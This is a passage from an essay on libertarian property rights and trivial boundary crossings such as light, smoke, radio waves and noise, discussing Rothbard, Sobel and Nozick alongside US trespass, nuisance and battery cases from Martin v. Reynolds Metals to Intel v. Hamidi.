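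Radio waves physically cross everybody's land, so Rothbard had to say whether the law should ban broadcasting. He answered that "we must refine our concept of invasion" to cover only crossings that interfere with the owner's use or enjoyment. A car that rolls onto a lawn takes up space that the owner can't use. Radio waves don't keep the owner out of anything, nobody can sense them, and they do no harm. He concluded that the test is whether a crossing interferes with the owner's senses.

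Under the resulting rule, smoke, noxious smells and anything else people can see, smell or touch are intrusions in themselves, and the holder only has to show that they arrived. Invisible and odourless gases, radio waves and low-level radiation are intrusions only if the holder proves that they harm him. Rothbard noted that virtually every person and object gives off some radiation, so banning it would mean banning the human race. If someone later discovered that radio waves cause cancer, a court should stop the waves.

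Rothbard wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt, in civil suits as in criminal ones, that a particular emitter's gas had made a particular holder ill. He would not accept statistics alone. Higher rates of lung cancer among smokers, he said, suggest a cause but do not prove one. When a writer on air quality complained that victims can almost never prove which emitter damaged them, Rothbard replied that we must then "assent uncomplainingly". Econlib, in a commentary on his earlier book, points out that when a million people pollute at once, nobody can show which of them caused which injury, so all of them can carry on polluting.

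In practice, the standard of proof is also a threshold, and a high one. Rothbard defended it by arguing that it is far better to miss an invasion than to coerce someone who may be innocent. This is sensible when the penalty is prison. But when a gas may be making children ill, it puts the emitter's freedom ahead of the children's health, and people who weigh those differently will want a different standard.

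Rothbard also let a polluter earn a right to keep polluting by getting there first. If an airport sends a certain number of decibels over empty land and someone later builds houses there, the airport owns an easement (a limited right over another person's land) to keep making that much noise. The residents can sue only over louder noise. An airport that opens beside existing houses has no such right. For the same reason, he thought an English court wrongly ruled against a pharmacist in *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879). The pharmacist's mortar and pestle had been shaking the house next door for years when a doctor there built a consulting room and sued to stop the pounding.

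Prior use sets a more neutral threshold than the senses do. The permitted level is whatever the first user was emitting when nobody used the land next door, so a sleeper and a stargazer could find it in the same records even if they agreed about nothing else. But this rule seems to give a smelter in an empty valley the right to make life miserable for whoever comes later, and it doesn't protect the first person in an old village to put up a porch light.

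Noise gave Rothbard the most trouble. People can hear it, so by his own account it ought to be an intrusion in itself. But he thought that nobody has a right to live as if in a soundproof room, and that only excessive noise should count, "however vague the concept". He approved of the courts' general approach, in which the judge considers the neighbourhood, the time of day and whether the noise would bother a person of ordinary sensibilities. Earlier in the same article, he had rejected the law's "reasonable man" as a guide to self-defence because "reasonable" is vague and subjective. In a footnote, he added that a test of unreasonableness is right for noise but not for smoke or smells, but he never explained the difference. A likely explanation is that a ban on audible sound would forbid conversation in the garden. That is a good reason for an exception, but it has nothing to do with the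 boundary.

### Whose senses?

The economist Robert Murphy revived the radio passage in *Nanoaggressions* (2015), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education about Firstenberg's lawsuit. He thought it refuted the photon examples that Friedman and another economist, Steven Landsburg, had used against libertarians. Gene Callahan was not persuaded. He asked how Rothbard would prove the owner wrong if the owner said he couldn't enjoy land full of radio waves. Rothbard would have struggled to do so, since he held as an economist that value depends on each person's preferences. In the pollution article, he says a farmer who loves his orchard might need $1 million to make up for smoke that does $100,000 worth of damage.

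Murphy answered in *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard’s Critics Actually Read* (2015) that the objection proves too much. If another car taps his bumper at a red light, he can claim a billion dollars for psychic damage, yet nobody concludes that a libertarian society must ban cars or that economists must stop treating value as subjective.

Murphy is right that a court needn't believe everything an owner says about his feelings. But the tap is an intrusion whatever the driver feels, because one car hit another, and only the amount owed is in dispute. Rothbard, by contrast, counts radio waves as an intrusion only if they interfere with the owner's use and enjoyment. A reader called Harold made a similar complaint under Murphy's post. He thought it circular for Rothbard to say that radio waves are not invasions partly because they do no harm, since harm is what the owner is trying to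 prove.

Rothbard could drop the word *enjoyment* and rely on the senses alone. Callahan's owner would then lose, because he couldn't tell without an instrument whether the transmitter was on. This is probably the best version of the rule, and it does fairly well on the test of whether people who disagree about harm can still agree on the threshold. The sleeper and the stargazer can agree that a light is visible even if they disagree about whether it matters.

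A threshold based on the senses still needs a reference person. Many teenagers can hear a tone of 17,000 hertz that most people over thirty can't. If the test is each holder's own senses, a device that emits this tone to keep cats away intrudes on the teenager next door but not on her parents, and a floodlight never intrudes on a blind man's garden. If the test is a typical person's senses, the teenager has to put up with the tone. Using the keenest human senses on record avoids having to decide whose distress matters, but it sets the threshold very low.

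Instruments make it even harder to draw the line at what people can sense. Another of Murphy's readers remarked that a radio senses radio waves and its owner does not. But the light that Friedman's neighbour gathers with a telescope does reach his eye, as does light that passes through spectacles. Counting everything a person can detect with a device would include radio waves again, while counting only what the naked senses detect would give a short-sighted holder less protection than her neighbour. The obvious compromise is to allow spectacles but not telescopes. The justification must be that spectacles give people ordinary sight, which again makes the typical person the standard.

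Whether people can perceive something also has little to do with whether it harms them. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell and can kill a sleeping family. Rothbard can forbid it only under the second part of his rule, which is explicitly based on harm.

The first part of Rothbard's rule forbids a good deal that hardly anyone minds. Callahan complained that Rothbard did not even attempt a case like barbecue smoke, and Murphy replied that Rothbard discusses smoke in the same few pages. Murphy is right, but what Rothbard says there makes barbecue smoke an intrusion in itself, just as a burglar's entry is, unless the cook was there first. The rule also makes the 3-watt lamp's light an intrusion if people can see it. At 10 kilometres on a clear night, the lamp looks roughly as bright as one of the brighter stars, so most of the 31,000 people who live within that distance could see it if nothing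 blocked their view. The rule exempts the Wi-Fi router, but it would exempt the lamp only if Rothbard treated light as he treats noise.

Murphy's second defence was that even if judges recognised an absolute right against photons, people would make contracts to get around it. Developers already require house buyers to accept rules about loud music at two in the morning, and they could add a clause about light. This would work well within one development, where everybody buys from the same seller and can read the rules first. But light and radio waves also reach people outside the development who have signed nothing.

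### The law's tangible object

The common law traditionally let an owner sue for trespass without proving damage only if a person or tangible object had entered the land directly. *Trespass and Nuisance*, a casebook chapter for law students, gives as one reason for this rule that owners needed a way to stop a repeated entry from becoming a legal right. Light, noise and fumes came under *nuisance*, the wrong of interfering substantially and unreasonably with another person's use and enjoyment of land. In a nuisance case, the owner had to prove real harm, and the court could weigh it against the usefulness of whatever caused it. So whether a court had to consider the amount of harm depended on whether it classed what crossed as an object.

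A dispute over an aluminium plant near Troutdale, Oregon, tested this arrangement. Between 1951 and the start of 1956, the plant released about 800 pounds of fluorides a day, in particles too small to see. Some settled on the grass and water of a nearby farm and poisoned the cattle. The trial court awarded the owners, the Martins, $71,500 for lost grazing and $20,000 because the ungrazed land had deteriorated. The company appealed, arguing that invisible particles could be a nuisance but not a trespass. The distinction mattered because Oregon gave owners six years to sue for trespass but only two for nuisance.

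The state's supreme court sided with the Martins. In *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co*, O'Connell (1959) noted that courts had already found trespass when shotgun pellets, drops of molten lead, soot, and spray from a theatre's cooling tower entered someone's land. He saw no good reason to limit trespass to visible objects, and preferred to consider an object's "energy or force rather than its size". Cracked foundations are the same harm to an owner whether a rock or a shock wave caused them.

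If any energy can be a trespass, though, lamplight can be too, so O'Connell made exceptions. A candle beam on a drive-in cinema's screen would be too trivial to support a legal claim, and so, ordinarily, would a grain of sand or diffuse light. But strong enough light can support one, as when someone accidentally focuses a powerful lens on a neighbour's lot and starts a fire.

He measured crossings by their energy but gave no figure for the level at which one stops being trivial. He said that whether a crossing is trivial depends on the nature of the owner's interest as well as on what the defendant did. His court had earlier refused to protect a drive-in cinema from a neighbour's floodlights, and he suggested that it might have decided otherwise if the neighbour had aimed them at the screen on purpose. He concluded that trespass "involves a weighing process", though a more limited one than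 nuisance does. To set the level of energy, a judge therefore had to decide which uses of land deserve protection.

O'Connell thought that harmless entries count because trespass law mainly protects a feeling, the owner's sense that nobody should interfere with what is his. Earlier judges also worried that even a harmless trespass might start a fight. O'Connell's explanation gives a reason for counting a harmless crossing, which a test based on energy does not, and it fits ordinary cases quite well. A stranger who walks through the garden at night may do no damage, but he offends the owner in a way that passing headlights don't. However, owners take offence at different things, and Firstenberg was plainly offended by his neighbour's router. A court that protects the feeling has to decide which owners' feelings are reasonable.

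In the next Oregon case, a pulp and paper mill opened near Veva Davis's house in Toledo. She and her husband testified that vibrations, smells, fumes and smoke had made the house uninhabitable, while the company's expert valued it at $4,750 with the mill running. In *Davis v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation*, Holman (1968) held that fumes and smells could also be a trespass. The court upheld Davis's compensation but set aside her punitive damages. Her husband had lived with the same smell but got nothing because the house was in her name, so the ruling still concerned a boundary and who owned what lay inside it.

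The company wanted the jury to balance the mill's usefulness, and its efforts to prevent harm, against Davis's losses. Holman said that jurors may do this in a nuisance case but not when they set compensation for a trespass. Judges weigh such things earlier, when they decide whether a whole kind of crossing counts as trespass, which is why flying a plane high above a house is not trespass.

This division of labour keeps only one of the two advantages of a boundary-based rule. Once judges have classified fumes as a trespass, a juror just has to decide whether fumes arrived. But the classification depends on how judges rank flying, papermaking and clean air.

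The Oregon case *Ream v. Keen* came closest to a rule that requires no judgment about harm. A grass-seed farmer burned the stubble on his field, with a state permit, and the smoke drifted over his neighbours' property, as he knew it would. The jury found for him, but Peterson (1992) held that the trial judge should have told the jurors that the farmer was liable and left them to decide only the amount of damages, if any. The farmer had argued that the invasion was "so trifling that the law would not consider it". Peterson agreed that some intrusions are that trifling, but said that this one wasn't. He also refused to weigh the farmer's hardship against the neighbours' injury. In a footnote, he noted that nobody had asked what verdict the jury should return if it found no damage at all, and cited conflicting precedents.

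Under this ruling, smoke is a trespass even without proof of harm, which is Rothbard's rule for visible pollutants. But Peterson didn't explain how he knew that the smoke wasn't trifling, so someone whose bonfire is a tenth the size of the farmer's couldn't learn from the opinion whether he may light it.

Most courts that gave up the tangible-object test were more cautious than this. In Alabama, J. H. and Sarah Borland had a farm across the road from a smelter that recovered lead from old car batteries. The smelter filtered its smoke through fibre bags, which should have removed over 99 per cent of the lead, but the bags caught fire twice, and the Borlands said lead had built up on their land. The trial judge found against them, partly because being next to the smelter had made the farm more valuable as commercial property. Jones (1979), in *Borland v. Sanders Lead Co., Inc*, reversed the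 decision because that reasoning would in effect let a factory take over the use of a neighbour's land without his agreement.

Jones adopted O'Connell's approach to invisible particles, then noticed that it might let every landowner in Alabama sue a passing motorist over exhaust fumes. He therefore required owners who complained of indirect invasions, such as drifting pollution, to show that the crossing affected their exclusive possession, that the defendant acted intentionally and could reasonably have foreseen the invasion, and that it did substantial damage to the land. A direct entry was still a trespass even if it did no damage. In 1985 the courts of Washington State added a similar requirement in a case about a copper smelter, because they feared lawsuits from every landowner within a hundred miles of a factory.

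Jones also discussed an Oregon case in which a woman complained that her son-in-law, who lived next door, made obscene gestures and shouted obscenities at her. The court thought it obvious that the light and sound that reached her from him were not a trespass to land. Jones explained that this was obvious only because the offence came from the meaning of the gestures and words, not the intensity of the light or noise. A friendly wave would have been just as visible and sent her about as many photons, so a physical measure misses some of what people most resent about their neighbours.

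Michigan's Court of Appeals kept the old test. The Empire Mine, an iron mine near the village of Palmer, blasted about three times a week. Residents complained of cracked masonry, sleeplessness, and gritty, oily dust that turned the snow grey or black. Each month's deposit was thinner than a sheet of paper, but four times what settled on surrounding communities. A jury awarded 52 residents a total of $599,199 for trespass but could not agree about nuisance.

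The court set aside the trespass award. In *Adams v. Cleveland-Cliffs Iron Co*, a different judge named O'Connell (1999) held that trespass requires the direct entry of a tangible object, and that noise, vibration and, in general, dust don't qualify. He described what had happened elsewhere much as a critic of boundary-based rules might. Courts that stopped requiring a tangible object could no longer presume damage without exposing every factory to endless claims, so they "grafted" a requirement of substantial damage onto trespass. They then began to weigh the damage against the factory's usefulness, which in effect turned trespass into nuisance. He thought an owner should not have to "justify exercising the right to exclude", and that only a narrow definition of trespass could protect owners from this.

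A reasonable physical argument supports drawing the line at objects. A stone on the lawn takes up space that the owner then can't use, whereas any number of light beams can pass through the same air. Rothbard said much the same about the car. People with opposite views about harm can agree that a stone has landed, so the tangible-object test works for stones.

Dust is a harder case. A layer as thick as a sheet of paper, about a tenth of a millimetre, adds up to roughly ten litres over a garden of 100 square metres. If a miner had tipped even a fraction of that over the fence from a bucket, it would probably have been a trespass. When the dust arrives on the wind, the Michigan court requires the owner to sue in nuisance instead and prove significant harm from an unreasonable interference. The dust takes up the same space either way, so the argument about space can't explain the difference.

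The Colorado Supreme Court combined the two approaches in *Public Service Company of Colorado v. Van Wyk* (2001). An electricity company had doubled the voltage of a power line from 115 to 230 kilovolts, and Mark and Erica Van Wyk, who lived beside it, sued over noise, electromagnetic fields and radiation. The court took *intangible* to mean incapable of being felt by touch. This made noise intangible even though people can hear it, as well as the fields, which no sense can detect and which every living thing produces. Rothbard would have put the noise and the fields on opposite sides of his line, but the court treated them alike because its test was touch rather than hearing.

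The court then allowed an owner to claim trespass for an intangible crossing, but only if the crossing physically damaged the property, as California's courts also require. The Van Wyks had alleged no such damage, so they lost on trespass but could go ahead with a nuisance claim. The court said it wanted to avoid too much liability, and thought the difficulty of proving minor damage would discourage lawsuits by "pestered property owners". That is a sensible aim for people who run a court system, but the argument is about the cost of lawsuits and the seriousness of the damage, and it doesn't follow from where the Van Wyks' property line ran.

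Except in the Oregon smoke case, these courts avoided asking about harm only when something solid had crossed the line. For smells, radio waves and light from lamps, they asked about harm either as part of trespass or in nuisance.

### Light on a body

The law of *battery*, or wrongful touching, has long required no damage. *Kisses and Laser Beams* (2022), a post on a Virginia criminal-law blog, collects cases in which an unwanted kiss or spitting on someone was enough. Virginia's courts say that even the slightest touch is a battery if done in a rude, insolent or angry manner.

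A beam of light has also counted as a touching. In September 1998, Jeremy Britt Adams, a senior at Gloucester County High School, shone a laser pointer into the right eye of Sergeant Steven Giles. Adams appealed his conviction for assault and battery on a law enforcement officer, arguing that the evidence proved neither a touching nor the necessary intent, according to the opinion published by Virginia Courts. The Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in 2000. Under the rule as summarised in LexPlug's *Adams v. Commonwealth Case Brief*, a beam of light can touch a person if the contact is objectively offensive or forcible and has some physical consequence.

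The one dissenting judge in *Adams v. Commonwealth*, Lemons, noted that the beam was of low intensity and that Giles hadn't seen it. Giles didn't know how long it had been on him, and reacted only when it shone in his eye. If it had been on his uniform before that, light of the same power had already been landing on him without anyone objecting. On LexPlug's summary, the crossing would have become a battery only when it reached his eye, because only then did it have a physical consequence. The threshold depends on what the light did to him and how offensive it was, even though the amount of light may not have changed.

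The reference to rudeness or anger explains why the boy with the laser committed a battery while a woman who switches on her porch light as someone walks past does not, and the sleeper and the stargazer could probably agree about both cases. Rothbard relied on a similar idea when he quoted an English judge of 1704, who held that the least touching of another in anger is a battery. But most light, smoke and noise comes from people who intend no offence. The owners of the Toledo mill presumably had no quarrel with Veva Davis, and a rule that covered only rude or angry acts would have left her with a house she could not live in.

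## Can small harms be exempted or discounted?

Defenders of boundaries who rely on consent, necessity or the senses are trying to exempt lamplight without having to say that its harm is too small to matter, though saying so would be simpler. A rule could ignore harms below a certain size, or it could count every harm but let small ones be outweighed more easily.

### The conflation problem

In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel says a moral theory has a *conflation problem* if it treats acts of very different seriousness as equally important. Theories are prone to this when they cover a large part of morality with one principle that an act either breaks completely or doesn't break at all. Sobel suspects that Kant's ethics has the problem too, because Kant asked whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction, and contradictions don't seem to come in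 degrees.

A right that is equally strong against every crossing treats a speck of soot on a man's arm, like the yearly itch, the same as the removal of his kidney. His ownership of his body can't explain why losing the kidney is worse. Sobel (2015), in *The Point of Self-Ownership*, points out that a person can also own a scrap of paper he has been meaning to throw away, and that damaging his body is obviously worse than damaging the paper.

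The blog post *Sobel’s New Argument Against Self-Ownership* gives the example of a shop that leaks a little oil into a neighbour's water. The neighbour might be unable to see, smell or taste the oil, might notice it without becoming ill, or might become slightly ill. Almost anyone would think some of these outcomes worse than others, but an unmodified principle of self-ownership forbids all three leaks and gives no reason to rank them.

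Some philosophers accept such conclusions. Sobel reports that Vallentyne, writing alone, thinks it unjust to injure one person slightly even to save millions of lives, but that it may be reasonable to act unjustly in such a case.

According to Sobel, the problem arises because defenders of self-ownership have usually held both that even the smallest harm makes a crossing an intrusion and that every intrusion needs the same amount of social good to justify it. If both claims are true, a man may not throw a stick for his dog, because the stick has a tiny chance of hitting someone he can't see. Defenders therefore have to give up at least one of the claims.

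### Four exceptions

Vallentyne and colleagues respond to the flying chip of stone by allowing four possible exceptions, for tiny probabilities, trivial harms, unforeseeable harms and enormous benefits to others. They don't say which to adopt, and a defender can choose any combination, which makes sixteen versions of the view, including the strict one with no exceptions. In every version, the right forbids acts that are foreseeably very likely to do someone significant harm, unless those acts prevent a catastrophe.

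Sobel complains that the exceptions have nothing in common except that each is meant to remove an embarrassing case. That alone wouldn't make them wrong, but he also argues that none of them works.

The exception for enormous benefits covers the firefighter but not the owner of a toaster or a porch light, who prevents no catastrophe. It is also open to a question that Sobel quotes from the philosopher Thomas Hill: if consequences decide what to do in the most extreme cases, why not in slightly less extreme ones?

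Unforeseeable harm is mostly irrelevant here, because drivers and pilots know that they impose small harms and risks. Sobel compares a normally safe flight with a game of Russian roulette in which the revolver has so many chambers that the chance of killing someone is the same. The pilot and the gunman can foresee the danger equally well. Sobel suspects that we allow the flight and condemn the game because flights do a lot of good and the game does almost none.

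He also argues against an exception for tiny probabilities. Suppose it covers any act with less than a one-in-a-million chance of crossing a given person's boundary. A government could then hold a lottery among 10 million citizens and take the loser's organs for patients who need them, since each citizen's chance of losing is only one in 10 million. It could also tax the rich by lottery. A defender could answer that the draw may violate nobody's rights, but the surgeon who then cuts the loser open is certain to cross his boundary. This seems a good answer to the lottery, but it doesn't help with the revolver. With enough chambers, pulling the trigger is itself an act with a tiny probability of harm, so the exception permits it.

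The cut-off also produces a jump. If an act carries a risk of 0.99 in a million, it violates no right. Adding 0.02 in a million makes it a full violation, as serious as any other, although the much larger risk that was already there made no difference. Nor does the cut-off depend on how many people bear the risk. It treats someone who exposes one person to a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer exactly like someone who exposes a billion people to it and can expect to kill one of them. (Separate acts by different people can add up in the same way.)

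The cut-off also ignores what the person imposing the risk gains. A man might give himself a one-in-10-million chance of gaining $1,000 by giving his neighbour a two-in-10-million chance of losing $1,000. The neighbour's expected loss is twice the man's expected gain. The act seems wrong, yet the risk is well below the cut-off.

Most of these complaints also apply to an exception for trivial harms. Such an exception has the further problem of permitting petty theft. If a harm worth a cent is too small to violate anyone's rights, a thief may take his neighbour's pennies or pins one at a time. Sobel thinks Nozick's tradition had good reason to forbid such thefts. He adds that a right that lapses whenever the owner loses little looks more like a useful social convention than a natural right.

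The philosopher Eric Mack has a reply that deals with the stolen pin. As Sobel explains it, people can live as they choose without ever crossing a boundary on purpose, but they can do almost nothing without crossing boundaries as a side effect. A rule can therefore forbid small intentional crossings, such as taking the pin, while permitting small unintended ones, such as getting soot on someone by driving, even if the victim minds both equally. This solution, which Sobel calls elegant, would also rule out the organ lottery.

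But it can't permit all unintended crossings. In Sobel's example, a man blows up his house to build a new one, knowing that the explosion will kill the person next door. He doesn't intend her death, and it doesn't help him build, but it has to count against him on any theory on which she owns her body. Mack therefore still has to say which side effects are small, and there will still be a jump in wrongness wherever he draws the line.

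### Twenty times the harm

Sobel himself suggests removing the jump by replacing the cut-off with a requirement that every intrusion produce good in proportion to its harm. Perhaps an intrusion that does an amount of harm *N* is permissible only if it produces at least 20*N* of social good. A penny's worth of harm would then require at least twenty pence worth of good, and a harm a thousand times as large would require a thousand times as much good.

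This is stricter than adding up gains and losses, because nobody may do *N* of harm to one person just to spare other people 5*N*. If the multiplier were 1 instead of 20, the rule would permit any intrusion that did at least as much good as harm. As the multiplier grows without limit, the rule approaches an absolute right. Sobel's figure lies between these extremes, and he doesn't claim much for it. His later paper uses 25 and describes the whole proposal as "a bit off-hand".

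Sobel doesn't measure particular harms, so the figures below are invented. Money stands in for whatever harm and social good consist of, and a death again counts as a $10 million loss. Sobel states his rule for a single infringement, but when one act affects many people, *N* presumably has to be the total harm to them.

| Act | Harm (*N*) | Good required (20*N*) | Good produced | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
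| Lighting a porch for a year, at a cost of 1 cent to each of 50 households | $0.50 | $10 | $30 | Yes |
| Driving to work past 1,000 people, at a cost of a hundredth of a cent each | $0.10 | $2 | $8 | Yes |
| Driving the same route for fun | $0.10 | $2 | $1 | No |
| Taking a kidney to save one life | $1 million | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| Killing one person to save twenty | $10 million | $200 million | $200 million | Yes |

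The lamp and the drive to work pass easily. The drive for fun fails even though the driver gains ten times as much as everyone else loses, so the proposal is still stricter than utilitarianism. The proposal also gives the result Sobel wanted for his tennis racket: a stranger may borrow it without asking if he needs it to fight off an attacker, but not if he just wants to try it out.

The verdict on the kidney is less secure because it depends on valuing the donor's loss at more than $500,000, or a twentieth of a life. If her loss were $400,000, the surgeon would need only $8 million worth of good and could take the kidney. People who hold that her body is hers usually think she may refuse without showing that her loss would exceed $500,000.

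Raising the multiplier would protect her but would also forbid some acts that many philosophers think permissible. One is diverting a runaway trolley that would kill five people onto a track where it will kill one, which saves only five times as much as it destroys. A multiplier of 5 would allow this, but with the figures in the table it would also allow the surgeon to take the kidney for $5 million worth of good. Sobel acknowledges that no single multiplier fits both intuitions. He says we could reject the framework, accept a few uncomfortable verdicts, or give more weight to intended harms than to foreseen ones. The last option would distinguish the two cases, since the surgeon intends to take the kidney, while the person diverting the trolley doesn't need anyone to be on the other track.

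Nicola Mulkeen objects that the rule allows severe harm to a few people whenever society gains twenty times as much, as in the last row of the table. David Gordon, who reports this in the Mises Institute's article, thinks it is a good objection but replies that a defender could limit Sobel's rule to trivial crossings. One can say that enough social good justifies shining light on a neighbour's wall without saying that enough of it justifies killing him. Gordon doesn't favour the proposal, but he thinks Mulkeen hasn't refuted this version.

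His repair blocks the killing but restores a cut-off. Suppose a crossing is trivial if it does no more than $100 of harm, and more serious crossings keep their traditional protection. Then $2,000 worth of good would justify doing $100 of harm, but only averting a catastrophe would justify doing $101 of harm. Sobel was trying to get rid of this kind of jump. A multiplier that rose gradually, from 20 for pennies to many thousands for a life, would do better. But someone would have to choose the multiplier for each level of harm, presumably by asking how bad each harm is.

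Mulkeen also objects on grounds of paternalism. Suppose the government makes coffee bars put vitamins in every cup, with great benefits to health, but one customer hates the vitamins. If the benefits are large enough, Sobel's rule seems to let the government overrule her. Gordon agrees that she should be able to refuse, but rightly says the case is irrelevant to the lamp, because people don't turn on their lights for the neighbours' benefit. Sobel's rule could protect the customer too if it didn't count benefits that people would rather do without.

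### Whose harm, and by whose measure?

If the rule measures harm by each holder's own view of it, one person who dreads photons can change whether the porch light is allowed. Suppose one of the 50 households in the table loses $2 a year instead of a cent. The total harm rises to $2.49, and the benefit needed to justify the light rises to $49.80, which is more than the lamp is worth to its owner. Sobel's rule is still easier on the owner than Nozick's crossing with compensation, since a large enough benefit can outweigh even an extreme dislike of light, though the rule multiplies that dislike by twenty.

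The alternative is to measure harm objectively, without deferring to the person whose boundary is crossed. Sobel argues that this abandons self-ownership. Suppose Joe, a competent adult, would much rather have strangers cross his boundary in one way than in another, but the objective scale ranks the way he prefers as more harmful. It would be absurd to tell Joe that, because he owns his body, strangers should cross his boundary in the way he likes less.

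Sobel thinks a subjective measure fits self-ownership better, but it weakens protections that libertarians want everyone to have. Some people wouldn't much mind if the state stopped them from eating saturated fat. They haven't consented just by not minding, but on a subjective measure they would have only a weak right to be left alone, because the strength of the right would depend on how much they cared about that freedom.

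Either way, Sobel's rule requires comparing one person's benefit with another's harm, which Nozick's scheme could avoid. For Carla to pay Dev for the light from her tennis court, Dev only had to know what would make up for it. Under Sobel's rule, someone has to decide whether the lamp benefits its owner twenty times as much as it harms the neighbours. Measuring both in money hides the difficulty, because a dollar means much less to a rich household than to a poor one.

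### What the proposal costs

The sleeper and the stargazer can't agree on the result of Sobel's rule until they agree about harm. For a lamp that lights the sky but no bedroom, the sleeper would put *N* close to zero and the stargazer would put it much higher. The rule makes the need for a harm judgment more explicit than a test of what people can sense does, so it is easier to argue about. But neither a stranger nor a court could apply it just by finding out what crossed the boundary.

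Whether a harm gets special protection still depends on whether it involves crossing a boundary, as it did under Nozick's scheme, but the amount of protection depends on the size of the harm. This may well be close to what most people believe about bodies and homes. However, it is a mixed rule, in which the harm determines which crossings are permitted.

Libertarians would also have to accept a good deal of taxation. Suppose a rich man would miss $1,000 about as much as most people would miss $10, and the money would save someone else from freezing. The gain is far more than twenty times the loss, so the state may take it. Sobel says that this follows from his proposal, and that the proposal gives up the idea that individuals are inviolable. He offers it as the best available repair, though he is more attracted to consequentialism. In *Libertarianism and Pollution*, Zwolinski similarly predicts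 that any solution that works would push libertarians away from Rothbard and Nozick towards the more moderate liberalism of Adam Smith, David Hume and Friedrich Hayek.

*Sobel's New Argument Against Self-Ownership* suggests a way to keep the rule absolute. The philosopher Roderick Long holds that the virtue of justice requires respect for self-ownership, and that no virtue can be fully understood apart from the others. Benevolence might then explain why it is worse to make a neighbour ill with oil than to let him taste it. According to the post, nobody had yet worked this out. Even if someone did, to act well people would still have to rank harms when they asked what benevolence requires.

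### Does every theory of rights have this problem?

A libertarian might reply that rival theories face the same problem. Freiman used car exhaust to make this point about Rawls's right of bodily integrity, and also makes it about Rawls's right of personal property. A driver who takes a wrong turn and spends ten seconds turning round in a stranger's driveway has infringed the stranger's right of personal property, and it's hard to see which of the driver's basic liberties required it. Sobel also says his argument applies to any theory with uniformly strong property rights, whether or not they come from self-ownership.

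The reply works well against anyone who cites trivial crossings as a reason to prefer Rawls to Nozick. But it doesn't solve the problem, and it leaves out how differently the two kinds of theory can respond. A follower of Rawls can say that basic liberties mainly constrain a society's laws and institutions, and let the legislature decide how much exhaust a car may emit. Hill similarly suggests applying Kant's principle of human dignity first to the system of public laws and only then to individual decisions. Legislators can then openly discuss asthma and the value of getting to work, because Rawls never promised that they could avoid such judgments. Rothbard did promise something like that when he rejected harm as too vague a basis for law, so a threshold based on harm undermines his position far more than Rawls's.

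## Can interference with ordinary use mark the line?

A judge could count a crossing as an intrusion if it stops the holder from using what is his, instead of measuring how bad the crossing is. A car parked across a driveway stops the owner from getting her own car out, but a passing radio signal doesn't stop her from doing anything. Rothbard appealed to use and enjoyment before he settled on whether the senses can detect the crossing, but judges have relied on the idea much more than he did.

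A test based on interference with ordinary use looks more neutral than one based on harm. The sleeper and the stargazer might disagree about how much it matters that a car is stuck for an afternoon, since one of them hardly ever drives, but both can see that it is stuck. The test also fits an ordinary view of what property is for. People want houses to live in and fields to plant, and if light from next door leaves them as free to do these things as before, it's hard to see what the boundary has failed to protect.

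### Bombers and e-mail

In May 1942 military planes began using an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina. The approach to one runway passed over the Causbys' chicken farm, 83 feet above the ground and 67 feet above the house. Bombers sometimes came low enough to blow old leaves off the trees, and at night the planes' lights lit up the farm. The noise frightened chickens into flying against the walls, which killed as many as ten in one day and about 150 in all. The family, who were also losing sleep, gave up the business. They sued the government for taking their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

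An old legal doctrine held that a landowner owns the air above his land to the edge of the universe. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it because it would open every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. The majority adopted a use test instead. An owner's property includes at least the airspace that he could build in or otherwise use with his land, even if he has left it empty. Flights over the land take his property only if they are so low and so frequent that they directly and immediately interfere with his enjoyment and use of the land.

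This plausibly explains why Huemer's homeowner can object to jets at 500 feet but not at 20,000. The high jets leave him free to do everything he could do before. The majority compared the bombers to an elevated railway at the same height, which would take part of the property even if none of its supports stood on the land. Low flights could also reduce a factory site to grazing land, or an orchard to a vegetable patch. People can check whether land has lost a use without judging how bad the loss is.

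But the justices also repeated a formula from an earlier case that the character of an invasion matters rather than the amount of damage, "so long as the damage is substantial". Someone still has to decide how much damage is substantial, and the justices declined to say exactly how high the owner's airspace reaches.

In dissent, Justice Hugo Black noted that even the majority seemed to accept that merely flying through the air above the farm took nothing. The noise and glare must therefore have made the difference, and he thought they could at most support an ordinary suit for damages. Nobody, he argued, would say that noisy cars on a highway take possession of the houses beside it. The majority answered such comparisons by distinguishing an earlier case, in which people living beside a railway had recovered nothing for its noise, vibration and smoke. Those trains ran next to the land, while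 the bombers flew over it. So two families might lose the same use of their bedrooms, one to trains and the other to planes, and only the second could say that the government had taken its property. The use test helps to decide which overhead flights count, but the boundary still determines who may complain of a lost use.

The test works best with machines. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass e-mails criticising the company's employment practices over 21 months, to as many as 35,000 staff addresses at a time. He did not breach any security, and he stopped writing to anyone who asked. Intel tried to block the messages, demanded that he stop, and then sued him for trespass to chattels, the wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. Two lower courts ruled for Intel, but in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi because his messages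 had neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired how they worked.

Intel complained that the messages had distracted its employees. The majority replied that this injury came from the messages' content, and no more harmed the computers than an unpleasant letter harms a mailbox. Earlier courts had ruled against senders of bulk advertising because the volume used up storage and processing power that internet providers needed for their customers. One group of senders had allegedly sent more than 60 million messages in ten months. People who disagreed about other matters, such as Intel's employment practices, could agree about both Intel's case and the earlier ones by looking at how the servers were running.

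Even for servers, the test must specify how much interference counts. Each of Hamidi's messages briefly took up some storage and processor time that Intel could not use for anything else. Intel relied on a federal judge's remark in a case about a company whose software visited eBay's auction site about 100,000 times a day. The judge had said that using even a small part of eBay's capacity deprived eBay of that part. Taken literally, this brings back the zero threshold, since every e-mail uses some capacity. The California majority therefore required a measurable loss, such as a loss of use that lasts long enough for someone to estimate the resulting loss. This standard is more neutral than "substantial" damage, because instruments can show whether a server has slowed down. But a threshold set at whatever is measurable would keep falling as better instruments detected smaller slowdowns.

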